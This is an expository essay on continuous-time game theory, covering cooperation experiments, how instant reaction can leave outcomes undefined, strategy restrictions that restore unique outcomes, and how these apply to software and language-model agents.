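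The same calculation for the entry game predicts that waiting stops being the better choice at 0%, 19.8% and 30.8% in the games of 10, 60 and 280 seconds, and at 40% with the clock frozen. All four figures are within about two percentage points of the median entry times. Calford gets similarly accurate predictions from a rule called minimax regret, under which a player chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what the player earned and what it could have earned had it known the other player's plan.

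Calford applied these rules only after seeing the main results, which makes their good fit less impressive. But minimax regret also fit the results when the experimenters reduced the reward for entering first in the game with 16 entry times. It predicted entry at 20%, and the median was about 20%, while the exact theory still predicted immediate entry. Minimax regret can also explain why practice didn't move people towards the exact equilibrium. Someone who enters at 19% never finds out how much longer the other player would have waited, so they remain unsure even after dozens of games.

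### Groups of four

The evidence so far comes from pairs. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) put people in groups of four for ten minutes. Each person had 25 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pot. Each contributed token grew to 1.2 and was shared equally among the four, so the contributor got back 0.3. If all four contributed everything, each earned 30 instead of 25. If even one contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything, those three earned 22.5 each, less than if nobody had contributed.

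Some groups could move their contributions at any time, while others made ten decisions a minute apart. Some could also chat freely by typing. An earlier version of the paper, by Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2012), lists the median contributions out of 25 tokens:

| | No chat | Free chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 0.71 | 10.75 |
| Continuous time | 3.89 | 25 |

Without chat, continuous time raised contributions only a little, and they declined as the game went on. Each of these conditions had just five groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it clearly rules out cooperation near the 89% reached by pairs. With chat, the median contribution in continuous time quickly rose to the maximum and stayed there.

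Oprea and colleagues think the groups without chat failed to coordinate. In a pair, a player who briefly cooperates is obviously inviting the other to follow. In a group of four, each of the others may think the invitation is for someone else, or wait to see who responds. Cutting one's contribution to punish a free rider also hurts the two people who did nothing wrong. The median player in continuous time without chat moved the slider by a total of 609 tokens in ten minutes, compared with 105 tokens with chat, which suggests that players without chat signalled a lot with little effect. Four buttons with fixed messages, such as "go left", and the colours of the other players didn't significantly help. Free chat let groups make explicit agreements, and in continuous time they almost never broke one that included all four members. Groups with ten decisions made three such agreements before the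 late stages, and two of them failed.

Larger groups probably find this harder still. If each of the others independently joins in with a probability of 90%, the chance that they all do is 73% in a group of four but only 31% in a group of twelve. In an earlier experiment that Oprea and colleagues cite, groups of twelve playing a different game showed no tendency to cooperate in continuous time.

However, the experiments with groups of four differed from those with pairs in more than group size. The groups chose from a range of contributions, and they played one long game, so they couldn't learn from a series of partners as the pairs did. The small benefit of cooperating is a less convincing explanation, because the benefit was similar in the prisoner's dilemma with y = 8, where the median pairs still cooperated at least 81% of the time. Full cooperation raised earnings by 25% in that game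 and by 20% in the groups of four. An experiment that changed only the number of players would show how much group size matters.

### From people to machines

If a lag matters only as a share of the whole interaction, two language-model agents with a lag of 10 seconds would need an interaction of about an hour and a half to match people in the 280-second entry game. In an interaction of just over three minutes, their lag would be as large a share as it was for the people whose game lasted 10 seconds, who entered almost at once. The experiment with different game lengths can't fully establish that only the share matters, because people in the shorter games also had less time to think. Calford expects automated agents to bring more of economic life close to continuous time.

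Some of the defections may be specific to people. Friedman and Oprea saw players switch to defection and back before their partner could respond, sometimes many times in a row, gaining a fraction of a cent each time. They attribute most of this to mistakes and to players relieving boredom at little cost. Software doesn't get bored, but a program that learns by trial and error may make similar moves while it explores, and it will keep making them if they raise its payoff.

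The small stakes are a more serious obstacle to applying the results. In continuous time, a player almost never gained more than one cent by switching to defection, and none of these experiments tested whether people would pass up a larger amount. A company whose agents play the running example a million times could earn 4,000 dollars from last-moment defections worth 0.4 cents each, which would be enough reason to program them to defect.

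People also needed practice. Many began by defecting, and people learned over a dozen or more games with different partners that cooperation usually benefits them. An AI agent that keeps no record from one interaction to the next can't learn this way after its release, so its developers would have to build in or train a willingness to start cooperating. Fast reactions won't help if both agents start by defecting and neither ever tries cooperating first.

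## When does instant reaction leave the outcome undefined?

As the reaction lag τ shrinks, a defector gains less, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation between less patient agents. But when τ is exactly zero, the outcome can be undefined even if both agents follow clear strategies, because a pair of strategies may be compatible with infinitely many outcomes or with none.

### No next moment

In a game played in rounds, anyone who knows the strategies can work out the outcome one round at a time. The strategies determine the actions in round one, then the actions in round two given what happened in round one, and so on. This method fails in continuous time, where no moment has a next one because there is always another moment between any two.

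Continuous time is not well-ordered. A set of times is well-ordered if every non-empty subset has an earliest member. Numbered rounds meet this condition, but the real numbers don't, because there is no earliest moment after noon. Stinchcombe (2013), in *Continuous Time Game Theory*, traces undefined outcomes to this fact, because a strategy has to lead from what agents choose now to what happens next, and continuous time has no next moment.

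Continuous time has no next moment, so we can't build the outcome step by step. We can only check whether a complete path of actions fits the agents' strategies. It fits if, at every moment t, each agent does what its strategy prescribes given everything that happened before t. Every path that fits is a possible outcome, and there may be no such path or more than one.

### A collapse with no first defector

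Suppose both agents use grim trigger with no lag. Each cooperates at time t if both have cooperated at every earlier moment, and otherwise defects. Permanent cooperation is consistent with these strategies. But Kern (2014) points out in *Four Essays on Decision and Game Theory* that they also allow a path on which both agents cooperate up to and including some time t\* and defect at every later moment. Up to t\*, the history contains only cooperation, so grim trigger prescribes cooperation. At any later time t, both agents have already defected at the moments between t\* and t, so it prescribes defection.

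On this path, every defection responds to earlier defections and none is the earliest, so neither agent breaks the rule. Since t\* can be any time, the two strategies have a continuum of outcomes. In a one-minute interaction with the payoffs of the running example, each agent earns 10t\* + 4(1 − t\*), which can be anything from 4 to 10. An agent that doesn't know which payoff it will get can't compare grim trigger with any alternative, so it makes no sense to ask whether the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

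The condition for grim trigger to hold, e^(−rτ) ≥ 4/7 in the running example, is correct for every positive lag τ. It doesn't apply at τ = 0 because it assumes that two agents using grim trigger will cooperate forever.

A single agent can face the same problem. In one of Stinchcombe's examples, an agent starts by playing 0 and at every later moment plays the highest number it has played so far. Playing 0 forever fits this rule, but so does playing 0 up to some time and 0.7 from then on. Kamada and Rao (2023), in *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, note that a lone agent can avoid this problem by following a timetable, which fixes its action at each time regardless of the past. An agent that cooperates conditionally can't do this, because its actions must depend on what the other agent has done.

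### Instructions that nobody can carry out

Suppose that agent A makes a single move at noon, such as placing an order, and agent B has instructions to make one move as soon as A has moved. B can't move at noon, because A has not moved before then. Any later time is too late, because B should already have moved halfway between noon and that time. Never moving also breaks the instruction, so no path of play satisfies it.

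Whether the outcome is defined depends on the exact wording of the instruction. Suppose B's instruction is "Defect at every moment after the other has defected" and A defects at noon. B then cooperates up to and including noon and defects at every later moment. B's defection has no first moment, but this instruction doesn't require one. "Switch as soon as the other has switched" does require one if the switch must happen at a specific moment, so it leaves the outcome undefined.

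Ordinary conditions can create the same problem because, as Kamada and Rao note, there may be no first time at which a condition holds. If a price rises smoothly through 100, there is no first moment at which it is above 100. An agent therefore can't obey "sell once, as soon as the price exceeds 100", although it can obey "sell once, as soon as the price reaches 100".

Kern gives an example in which agents can only cooperate or defect. Each agent starts by cooperating and defects at any later moment if nobody has defected yet. An agent could use this rule to test the other once, as early as possible. Permanent cooperation breaks the rule. A first defection at any later time t also breaks it, because nobody had defected by t/2, so the agents should have defected then.

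One way to avoid such problems is to stop the clock, as Calford and Oprea did when they froze their entry game to give the other player time to respond. Rosu's *Multi-Stage Game Theory in Continuous Time* (2006) does the same in a model of a stock market. When one trader sells and leaves, the others may want to act immediately, and any delay would leave them worse off. The model therefore allows several rounds of the game to take place at the same instant.

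### Matching against mismatching

The instruction to move as soon as A has moved fails only in the moments just after noon. In an example Stinchcombe published in 1992, the instructions fail everywhere. Two agents choose between 0 and 1, and both start with 0. Agent 1 tries to mismatch agent 2, so it plays 1 if agent 2 has played only 0 for some stretch leading up to the present, however short, and otherwise plays 0. Agent 2 tries to match agent 1, so it plays 1 if agent 1 has played only 1 for some such stretch, and otherwise plays 0.

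No path obeys both rules throughout any interval, however short. Suppose one did. Agent 2 could not play 0 throughout any part of the interval, because agent 1 would then play 1 throughout that part and agent 2 would have to match it. Agent 2 must therefore play 1 at some moment in the interval. It does this only if agent 1 has just spent a stretch playing 1, and agent 1 does that only if agent 2 has just spent a stretch playing 0, which we have already ruled out.

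The proof in Stinchcombe's notes supports the claim about intervals, which is enough to show that the pair of strategies has no outcome. The notes also state a stronger result, that every path breaks the rules at every moment after the start. This is too strong, because if both agents play 0 until time 5 and agent 1 then switches to 1, the path obeys both rules at time 5.

### Gaps between moments are not enough

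These problems can arise even when agents have reason to move only at separate times. In an example from Kamada and Rao, those times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each time except the last has a next one (1/4 is followed by 1/3), but there is no first one. The rule is to move at one of these times if nobody has moved before. Suppose someone moves at time 1/m. The rule allows this only if nobody has moved before, but then everyone should have moved at the earlier time 1/(m + 1). If nobody ever moves, they have all broken the rule at time 1. So no path is consistent with the rule.

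A slightly different rule allows two outcomes when two agents follow it. At time 1/m, each agent moves if the other has moved at every earlier time on the list. Both agents follow this rule if neither ever moves, and also if both move every time. As with grim trigger, every move depends on earlier moves, and there is no first move to determine the rest.

This trouble arises only when moments crowd together towards the past. Moments that crowd together towards the future, such as times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, don't cause it. Infinitely many of them come before time 1, but there is a first one and each has a next one, so anyone can work out the outcome step by step, as in a game with rounds.

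### Copying the present

In all of these examples, agents respond only to what happened at earlier moments. Suppose instead that each agent does what the other is doing now. At any moment, this rule has two solutions: both agents cooperate or both defect. The solution at one moment does not constrain the solution at another, so the agents could switch together in any pattern. If one agent matches the other's current action and the other does the opposite, there is no solution at any moment. With the actions written as a and b, each either 0 or 1, the rules require both a = b and b = 1 − a. This failure does not depend on the ordering of time, and programs that decide by reading each other's code can have the same circularity.

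Two agents that copy each other's present actions could switch so irregularly that their flow payoffs cannot be added up. Kamada and Rao object to assigning a payoff to such behaviour, because the choice would be arbitrary and can determine the results. If the assigned payoff is low enough, agents can threaten to behave irregularly whenever someone deviates, and under some conditions this threat can sustain any behaviour.

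### Which games always have exactly one outcome?

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005) gave a general answer in *Trees and Extensive Forms*. They represent a game as a tree, in which each course of play is a path through decision points. They proved that every combination of strategies leads to exactly one outcome if and only if the tree is "up-discrete" and "regular". In an up-discrete tree, any collection of decision points along a single course of play has an earliest member, which is the well-ordering condition again.

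Regularity excludes a rarer defect, in which an endless series of decisions leads towards several continuations and the agent never gets to choose among them. In one example, each decision to continue narrows a range of numbers, which shrinks towards the range from 1/4 to 3/4. No decision point lets the agent choose between the lower half of that range, its midpoint and its upper half, so an agent that always continues arrives at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 all at once.

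Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use the term "differential games" for games in which agents choose an action at every moment of continuous time. These games have regular trees, but they fail the test because the trees are not up-discrete. Even with only one player, some strategies have no outcome and others have a continuum of outcomes. Whether a game passes the test depends only on its tree, so changing the payoffs or the number of players makes no difference.

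Infinitely long games can still have defined outcomes. Infinitely repeated games do, and so does a model by Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart in which players exchange infinitely many messages and then make a decision. In that model, the decision points get closer together only as time moves forward.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe the rules of a differential game as complete but inconsistent. The rules always make clear who can do what, but decisions that are each allowed on their own may not combine into a definite result. This limits what an agent can achieve through commitment, because even if it binds itself to a definite response to every possible history, the outcome may still be undefined.

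The published version, *Trees and extensive forms* (2008), reaches the same conclusion about differential games. Kern reports that a 2011 comment, written with both authors, corrected one condition in the paper's definition of a game and restated the affected results. Continuous-time games still fail the corrected test. Some theorists keep continuous time by restricting the strategies that agents may use. Simon and Stinchcombe's *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (1989) instead treats time as an infinitely fine grid, and Alós-Ferrer and Kern's *Repeated games in continuous time as extensive form games* (2015) redesigns the game tree itself.

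### Do real machines face this problem?

Software never literally lacks an outcome. A processor carries out a limited number of instructions per second, and every message takes time to arrive. Only finitely many events can therefore happen in any finite period, and a finite set of times always has an earliest member. If agents can respond only after a positive lag τ, each of the problematic rules produces a single outcome:

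| Rules | Outcome with instant reaction | Outcome with a lag of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents use grim trigger | Permanent cooperation, or collapse just after any time t\* | Permanent cooperation |
| B moves once, as soon as A has moved | None | B moves τ after A |
| Agent 1 mismatches, agent 2 matches | None | A repeating cycle of length 4τ |
| Agents move at time 1/m if nobody has moved yet | None | Agents move at the earliest such time their clocks can register |

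With grim trigger and a reaction lag of τ, a defection now would require another at least τ ago, which would require one at least 2τ ago, and so on. After finitely many steps, this chain reaches the start of the interaction, when both agents were cooperating. Cooperation therefore cannot collapse without a first defector, however short the lag.

A model that leaves the outcome undefined has omitted something that would decide it in practice, such as the resolution of a clock or the order in which messages arrive. Sometimes the deciding factor is a detail of the code. For example, two agents might each follow the rule of moving at time 1/m if the other has moved at every earlier time on the list. A real clock can register only finitely many of these times, so at the earliest one there are no earlier times to check. Most programming languages treat a statement about every item in an empty list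 as true, so both agents would move then and at every later time on the list. If the programmer had also required at least one earlier move, neither agent would ever move.

### When microseconds decide the result

Suppose two agents each check the other's current action once every millisecond and copy it. Agent A starts out cooperating and agent B starts out defecting. If A checks first, it copies B's defection, and both defect from then on. If B checks first, it copies A's cooperation, and both cooperate from then on. If they check at exactly the same moment, they swap actions every millisecond and take turns exploiting each other. In the running example, each agent earns 4 a minute if A checks first, 10 if B does and 9 if they tie. A microsecond's difference in the timing of the first check can therefore determine how much both agents earn, even though neither has changed its strategy.

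Programmers call this a race condition. The result depends on which process acts first, and the program doesn't control the order. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, traced a large outage in October 2025 to a race condition in the automated system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, its database service. The system left one region's address record empty and failed to repair it. According to InfoQ (2025), the failure also disrupted other services that rely on DynamoDB, including the launch of new virtual servers.

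AWS describes the race condition as latent, meaning it was in the software before it did any harm. Testing may miss such a defect if the harmful timing is rare. The outage involved no conflict of interest, since one company owned the whole system. When agents have opposed interests, an agent that gains from a particular order of events also has a reason to try to bring it about.

### Faster and faster switching

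Suppose agent 2 matches agent 1's action and agent 1 does the opposite of agent 2's. If both react with a lag τ, the outcome is defined, but the agents switch constantly. Starting from mutual defection, agent 1 cooperates alone, then both cooperate, then agent 2 cooperates alone, and then both defect again, with each stage lasting τ. In the running example, agent 1 earns 4, 0, 10 and 18 a minute in the four stages and agent 2 earns 4, 18, 10 and 0, so both average 8 whatever the lag.

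As the lag shrinks, the average payoff remains stable, but the path of actions never converges because each agent switches more often. Kern describes a similar difficulty, the chattering problem, for an agent that cooperates in odd-numbered periods and defects in even-numbered ones as the periods become shorter. The switching matters in practice if it carries any fee. With a lag of one millisecond, each agent switches 30,000 times a minute. A fee of a thousandth of a point per switch would total 30 points a minute, far more than the 8 each agent earns.

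Engineers call infinitely many switches in a finite time Zeno behaviour. Kamada and Rao give the example of an agent that moves at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The agent pauses after every move, but each pause is half as long as the one before. The rule fixes every move before time 1. But if each move is a switch between cooperating and defecting, the agent's action just before time 1 is undefined, because there is no last switch.

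Continuous time has no last moment before an event, just as it has no first moment after it. This matters when someone else's action depends on what was happening just before the event. In Rosu's market model, a buyer's order should be filled at the price in force just before it arrives. If the price had been jumping faster and faster up to that point, there would be no such price, so Rosu allows only strategies that limit the number of jumps.

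A real machine would stop switching when it could no longer keep up. Suppose the interaction lasts a minute, the agent starts by cooperating, and each switch takes a microsecond. The agent can make the first 25 switches on time but not the 26th, so it ends the minute defecting. A machine twice as fast can make 26 switches and ends up cooperating. Each further doubling of speed reverses the final action.

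## Which limits on strategies restore a single outcome?

The simplest repair is a fixed reaction lag. Suppose an agent's action at time t can depend only on what happened up to time t − τ, where τ is positive. Grim trigger then means cooperating at t if both agents cooperated at every moment up to t − τ, and defecting otherwise. We can work out what two such agents do in stretches of length τ:

- Before time τ, neither agent has anything to respond to, so both cooperate.
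- From τ until just before 2τ, each agent responds only to events before τ. Both cooperated then, so both continue.
- From 2τ until just before 3τ, each responds only to events before 2τ, which we already know, so both continue again.

After n steps, we know everything that happens before time nτ. Every moment comes before nτ for some n, so the two strategies have exactly one outcome, permanent cooperation.

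The same steps work for any pair of strategies with this lag, whatever has happened so far. The lag must also apply to an agent's reactions to its own past actions. Stinchcombe's lone agent, which plays the highest number it has played so far, has no other agents to observe, so a delay in observing others would not give it a single outcome.

A fixed lag τ rules out every response faster than τ, but it requires choosing a value for τ. Rosu notes that giving all players the same inertia effectively returns the game to discrete time. The more general restrictions on strategies don't require choosing a specific lag.

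One limit has each agent choose a list of times as part of its strategy. At each listed time, the agent looks at the history and commits to a plan until the next one. *A Note on the Definition of Strategies in Opportunity Hunting Games* (Eilat, Neeman and Solan, 2025) describes this approach, which optimal control theorists use. Between neighbouring times on the two agents' combined list, both plans are fixed, so the proof above works with stretches of unequal length. However, an agent can't respond to a defection until its next listed time. It may always do slightly better with a denser list, in which case no list is best. In the paper's search game, this method would yield only ε-equilibria.

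### Inertia of any positive length

James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod proposed a weaker requirement in 1993. In Rosu's version, at every time t an agent must keep its action fixed for some positive period, whatever the others do during it. The period has no minimum length and can vary with the history, so it might be a second after one history and a nanosecond after another.

Inertia is enough to give a single outcome because it fixes both agents' actions for some time at the start, then for some further time, and so on. The periods may shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit before time 1. Even then, everything that happens before time 1 is determined, and inertia applies again from there.

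Inertia excludes grim trigger with instant reaction, because an agent that keeps its action fixed for a millisecond can't respond to a defection half a millisecond in. Rosu points out that others can exploit this delay. Bergin and MacLeod therefore enlarge the set of strategies again, using what mathematicians call completion. They take sequences of strategies that respond faster and faster and whose outcomes get closer and closer together, and count each sequence as a new strategy. Its outcome is the limit of the sequence's outcomes. An agent can then respond immediately, although no strategy in the sequence does.

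Completion also changes which strategies are in equilibrium. A pair of strategies in the completed set is an exact subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if the inertial strategies approaching it are ε-equilibria with ε falling to zero. In the one-minute version of the running example, an agent facing grim trigger can gain at most 8τ by defecting at the last moment. This gain falls to zero as the lag does, so agents in the completed set can cooperate until the end without having to tolerate small losses.

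But taking limits can erase the order of events. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) gives an example in which Alice stops at time 1/2ⁿ and Bob stops at twice that time, after seeing her stop. As n grows, both times approach zero. In the limit, both are active at time zero and inactive at every later time. This path doesn't show that Alice stopped first, and it has no moment at which either of them stops.

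### Several moves at one instant

A model can preserve the order of moves by letting agents move one after another without any time passing, as Simon and Stinchcombe do. An instruction for B to move as soon as A has moved then has an outcome. If A moves at noon, B also moves at noon, but after A.

Rosu uses a similar device called layered times. Each moment is a pair (t, n), where t is the clock time and n is the number of rounds already played at that time. The moment (noon, 0) comes before (noon, 1), and both come before any later clock time. In the stock-market model, the clock stops when a trader submits an order for immediate execution and restarts once a round passes without such an order. The clock can stop at only finitely many instants, with only finitely many rounds at each.

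Kamada and Rao doubt that agents can realistically take turns in no time at all, and their framework rules it out. They found that this restriction matters in only one of their applications, a game between two criminals who can act only when random opportunities arise. To respond to the other's move, a criminal must wait for the next opportunity, and the delay can be inefficient.

### Limiting the number of moves

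Simon and Stinchcombe also restrict the strategies themselves. In this approach, a move is a change of action, such as switching from cooperation to defection, and an agent that keeps its current action is not moving. Kamada and Rao restate the restrictions as three conditions:

- For any finite period, there is an upper limit on how many moves the strategy can produce. An agent that has already reached the limit by departing from its strategy may move only once more.
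- If the other agents stay still from now on, the strategy leads to exactly one path, with finitely many moves in any finite period.
- If two histories contain the same moves, but at slightly later times in one of them, the strategy prescribes the same action after both.

The first two conditions guarantee a single outcome. Assuming nobody else moves, each agent's strategy gives a definite time for its own next move, if it has one. The earliest of these moves takes place, and we repeat the calculation from there. Because the number of moves is limited, finitely many repetitions cover any finite period.

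Requiring an upper limit on an agent's moves also excludes some useful behaviour. An agent that copies every switch by its partner breaks this condition, because the partner might switch any number of times. Kamada and Rao's example of an oil refinery that processes a batch each time a well delivers one breaks it for the same reason. Even a rule to move at two set times, whatever has happened before, breaks the condition. If the agent has already made too many moves by mistake, the rule still requires two more, but the condition allows only one.

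The continuity condition excludes strict deadlines. For example, a supplier might keep delivering if payment arrives by noon and otherwise stop. Paying at noon and paying a microsecond later would then lead to different actions, which the condition forbids. Many grim-trigger strategies that punish a partner for moving at the wrong time violate the condition for the same reason. Simon and Stinchcombe need continuity to relate outcomes in continuous time to outcomes on ever finer grids, but they note that a single outcome doesn't require it.

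### Traceability and frictionality

Kamada and Rao replace these conditions with two weaker ones. A strategy is traceable if, after any history, at least one path is consistent with it when the other agents make no further moves. It is frictional if it has the agent move only finitely many times in any finite period, whatever the others do.

Traceability excludes the rule "move at time 1/m if nobody has moved yet", under which no outcome is possible. Frictionality excludes the rule "move at time 1/m if the other agent has moved at every earlier time of that form", under which two outcomes are possible. Kamada and Rao proved that if every agent's strategy meets both conditions, there is exactly one outcome after any history. Each condition concerns one agent's strategy, so a designer can check an agent without knowing which others it will meet.

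Traceability alone doesn't guarantee a single outcome, because some combinations of traceable strategies have no outcome. The proof determines the agents' moves one at a time and requires both conditions at every step.

Inertia overlaps with Kamada and Rao's conditions, but neither implies the other. Suppose an agent moves at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. At any time before 1, it has a definite wait until its next move, and from time 1 onwards it never moves. The strategy therefore has inertia, but it is not frictional because it produces infinitely many moves before time 1.

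Suppose an agent makes a single move, at twice the time of the other agent's first move. If the other agent moves after 10 seconds, this agent moves after 20. It moves at most once and always at a definite time, so its strategy is traceable and frictional. But the strategy doesn't have inertia, because there is no initial period during which the agent is certain to stay still. However short the period, the other agent could move in the first third of it, and the response would come before the period ended.

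An agent that copies every move of its partner after a short delay isn't frictional either, since it would move infinitely often if its partner did. Kamada and Rao allow one such agent, provided that it moves only finitely often whenever the others do. With two such agents, the outcome may not be unique. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If both agents copy each other with a fixed lag, neither strategy is frictional, but the proof at the start of this section shows that the pair has a single outcome.

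### Naming the next move

In 1992, Stinchcombe looked for the largest set of strategies that always gives a single outcome. According to Kern, the answer depends on requiring each strategy to always identify the agent's next move.

Eilat and colleagues use a version of this idea in a game in which two players search for a prize through costly inspections. After any history, a player's strategy gives a probability distribution over the time of its next inspection, which must be strictly later than the present. The player whose time comes first inspects, and both then choose new times. If both choose the same time, only one inspects.

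A player in this model can inspect infinitely often, for example at times 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These times approach 1, when the player again chooses a later time. But a player can't choose the earliest of the times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because there isn't one.

### When chance plays a part

Inertia is harder to define when agents respond to partly random events, such as price changes, arrivals and breakdowns. If an agent must fix its waiting period before it sees these events, it can't commit to staying still for even a microsecond, because a price might jump in that time. Kamada and Rao give the example of people who share a forest that grows at a random rate. In the equilibrium they study, there is some probability of a second harvest within any interval after the last one, however short.

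The waiting period could instead depend on future chance events. The agent can then respond to them as quickly as it likes, and the outcome is still unique. But the agent's expected payoff may be undefined, because some sets of numbers are too irregular to have a probability. Suppose agent 2 moves at a set time, and agent 1 responds at one of two times depending on whether a random number falls in such a set. Every value of the random number leads to a single outcome, but the probability that agent 1 responds at the earlier time is undefined, so we can't calculate an expected payoff.

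Banning every strategy that can produce such behaviour would also exclude harmless rules. Agent 2's rule is harmless, but its behaviour becomes irregular too if it responds to agent 1's move. Kamada and Rao therefore first call a strategy quantitative if the agent's behaviour always has well-defined probabilities, whatever traceable and frictional strategies the others use. They then call a strategy calculable if the agent's behaviour has well-defined probabilities whenever the others use quantitative strategies. Agent 2's rule is calculable, but agent 1's is not. If all agents use calculable strategies, every agent's behaviour has well-defined probabilities. No larger set of strategies that includes all the quantitative ones can guarantee this.

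| Condition | Problem it removes | Useful strategies lost | Chance events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag τ | No outcome or several | Any response quicker than τ | Allowed, if probabilities are well defined |
| Limit on moves, and one path when others stay still | No outcome or several | Answering every move without limit | Not in the original |
| Continuity | Outcomes that depend on the choice of grid | Strict deadlines | Not in the original |
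| Inertia | No outcome or several | Delays that shrink towards the start | Not in the original |
| Traceability with frictionality | No outcome or several | Two agents that each answer every move | Allowed, with calculability |
| Naming the next move | No outcome or several | Responses at the same instant | Allowed |
| Layered times, with inertia | No moment for an immediate response | Endless exchanges at one instant | Allowed |

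### Are the excluded strategies really unavailable?

Kern objects to restricting strategies after defining a game. The game fixes what an agent can do at each moment, and a strategy is a choice for every such moment. If a modeller then bans some combinations of choices, an apparent equilibrium may survive only because the model excludes a profitable deviation for technical reasons. Rapsch makes the same objection and shows that restricting paths instead of strategies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we allow only paths on which an agent keeps each action for at least a moment. An agent's strategy can still be to play 1 at time zero and 0 at every later time, but no allowed path is consistent with it.

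Alós-Ferrer and Kern avoid the objection by building the conditions into the game, so that every strategy in it is available and every combination of strategies leads to a single outcome. They show that these strategies are equivalent to a particular restricted class of strategies in the ordinary continuous-time game. This equivalence indicates which of the existing restrictions a modeller can justify.

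The objection is weaker for machines. If a program can't respond within a microsecond, a model that excludes such fast responses describes it correctly, and the program's owner couldn't profit from them anyway.

### Which condition fits software agents?

A minimum reaction lag, combined with a cap on the rate of moves, fits software best. A language-model agent's response time can vary, because the stretch-by-stretch proof needs only a positive lower bound on the lag. Both inertia and Kamada and Rao's conditions allow arbitrarily short delays, which no machine can achieve. For example, an agent that needs a millisecond to respond can't move at twice the time of its partner's first move if the partner moves within the first millisecond.

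The lag restricts only responses, so an agent could still plan in advance to switch infinitely often in a finite time. A cap on moves prevents this. If a platform accepts at most ten actions a second from each agent, no agent can make more than 600 in a minute, so every strategy meets Simon and Stinchcombe's limit. But the cap can't replace the lag. An instruction to move once, as soon as the other agent has moved, satisfies any cap and still has no outcome unless the model allows several moves at one instant.

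A cap can also leave an agent defenceless. Suppose an agent in the one-minute running example may switch only ten times, and its partner provokes it into using all ten switches in the first half-minute, the last of which leaves it cooperating. The partner can then defect for the second half-minute and earn 9 instead of the 5 it would get from cooperating. The agent earns nothing in that time, when it could have earned 2 by defecting. It can protect itself by saving its last switch for a permanent move to defection.

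Calculability is easy to satisfy when agents have limited computation. A program can read only finitely many digits of a random number before it acts, so it can't test whether the number belongs to one of the irregular sets that make calculability fail. Chance still matters because processing and network delays vary. Any given delays produce one outcome, but slightly different delays can produce another, as with the two agents that copy each other every millisecond. A realistic model should therefore treat the delays as random.

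Continuity is the limit that suits software least, because programs routinely enforce exact deadlines. Layered times resemble how many computer systems keep records, with a sequence number preserving the order of messages that carry the same timestamp.

Any positive lag is enough to restore a single outcome, but its length still affects what agents do. In Calford and Oprea's market-entry experiment, people waited longer to enter as the lag became a smaller share of the game. A model that assumes only that some lag exists, as inertia does, can't predict this behaviour because it doesn't specify the lag's length.

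## Does a fine discrete grid give the same answer as continuous time?

On a grid, any set of strategies leads to exactly one outcome, because we can work it out one step at a time. But the outcome may depend on the length of the steps, which modellers often choose for convenience. A grid is a good substitute for continuous time only if its predictions converge as the steps get shorter.

For some strategies, the outcome never converges as the grid gets finer. Suppose a buyer in a one-minute interaction pays at the first step at or after the 30-second mark, and the supplier delivers only if the payment arrives by 30 seconds. If the minute is divided into an even number of equal steps, one falls at exactly 30 seconds and the supplier delivers, but if the number is odd, the payment is late and the supplier doesn't deliver. Adding one step therefore reverses the outcome, however fine the grid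 is.

### The approximation theorem

Simon and Stinchcombe avoid this problem by admitting only strategies whose outcomes converge to the same limit on every sequence of ever finer grids, which is the purpose of the restrictions described in the previous section. They define the continuous-time outcome as that limit. They then prove two results about ε-subgame perfect equilibria, which are strategies that remain an ε-equilibrium after every possible history:

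- Take any subgame perfect equilibrium of the continuous-time game and any positive ε. Under weak conditions, every sufficiently fine grid has an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium within ε of it.
- Suppose that ε-subgame perfect equilibria on finer and finer grids approach a set of continuous-time strategies, in a suitably strict sense, while ε falls to zero. Those strategies are then an exact equilibrium in continuous time.

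The prisoner's dilemma shows why the theorem needs ε. If the one-minute running example is divided into n equal steps and both agents know n, backward induction leads to constant defection however large n is, so each agent earns 4 in every exact equilibrium. In continuous time, permanent cooperation is also an equilibrium and earns each agent 10, but no exact equilibrium on any grid approximates it.

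A small tolerance removes the gap. The most an agent can gain by defecting against grim trigger is 8τ, which is 8/n on this grid. After any defection both agents defect for good, which is an exact equilibrium for the rest of the minute. Grim trigger is therefore an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium whenever ε is at least 8/n:

| Steps in the minute | Step length | Payoff in exact equilibrium | Tolerance needed for a payoff of 10 |
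|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 second | 4 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 75 milliseconds | 4 | 0.01 |
| 6,000 | 10 milliseconds | 4 | 0.0013 |
| 60 million | 1 microsecond | 4 | 0.00000013 |

In Stinchcombe's payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 per unit of time, so his threshold equals the length of one step.

About the same tolerance also allows many other outcomes. Suppose that agent 1 defects in every fourth step, including the last, and cooperates otherwise, while agent 2 always cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. Agent 1 averages 12 and agent 2 averages 7.5. Agent 2 gains most by defecting in the second-last step. It then gets 18 and 4 in the last two steps instead of 10 and 0. This raises its average by 12/n, so a tolerance of 0.002 is enough with 6,000 steps. Stinchcombe notes that such equilibria cover the whole range of the folk theorem, from constant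 defection to full cooperation.

### The order of the limits

The answer therefore depends on whether the step or the tolerance shrinks first. If the tolerance is fixed at 0.01, cooperation to the end is an equilibrium on every grid of 800 or more steps. On the 800-step grid, any tolerance below 0.01 rules it out, and at zero tolerance only constant defection remains.

If the step length and the tolerance shrink together, the result depends on their ratio. With a tolerance of 10/n, grim trigger can sustain cooperation on every grid. With a tolerance of 1/n, agents that don't randomize must always defect. In the last step, cooperating earns at least 4/n less than defecting, which exceeds the tolerance, and backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier step.

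Checking for convergence doesn't reveal this, because a program that solves the game exactly by backward induction will find constant defection at every step length. That result is still a poor guide to how agents behave if they ignore gains of a hundredth of a point.

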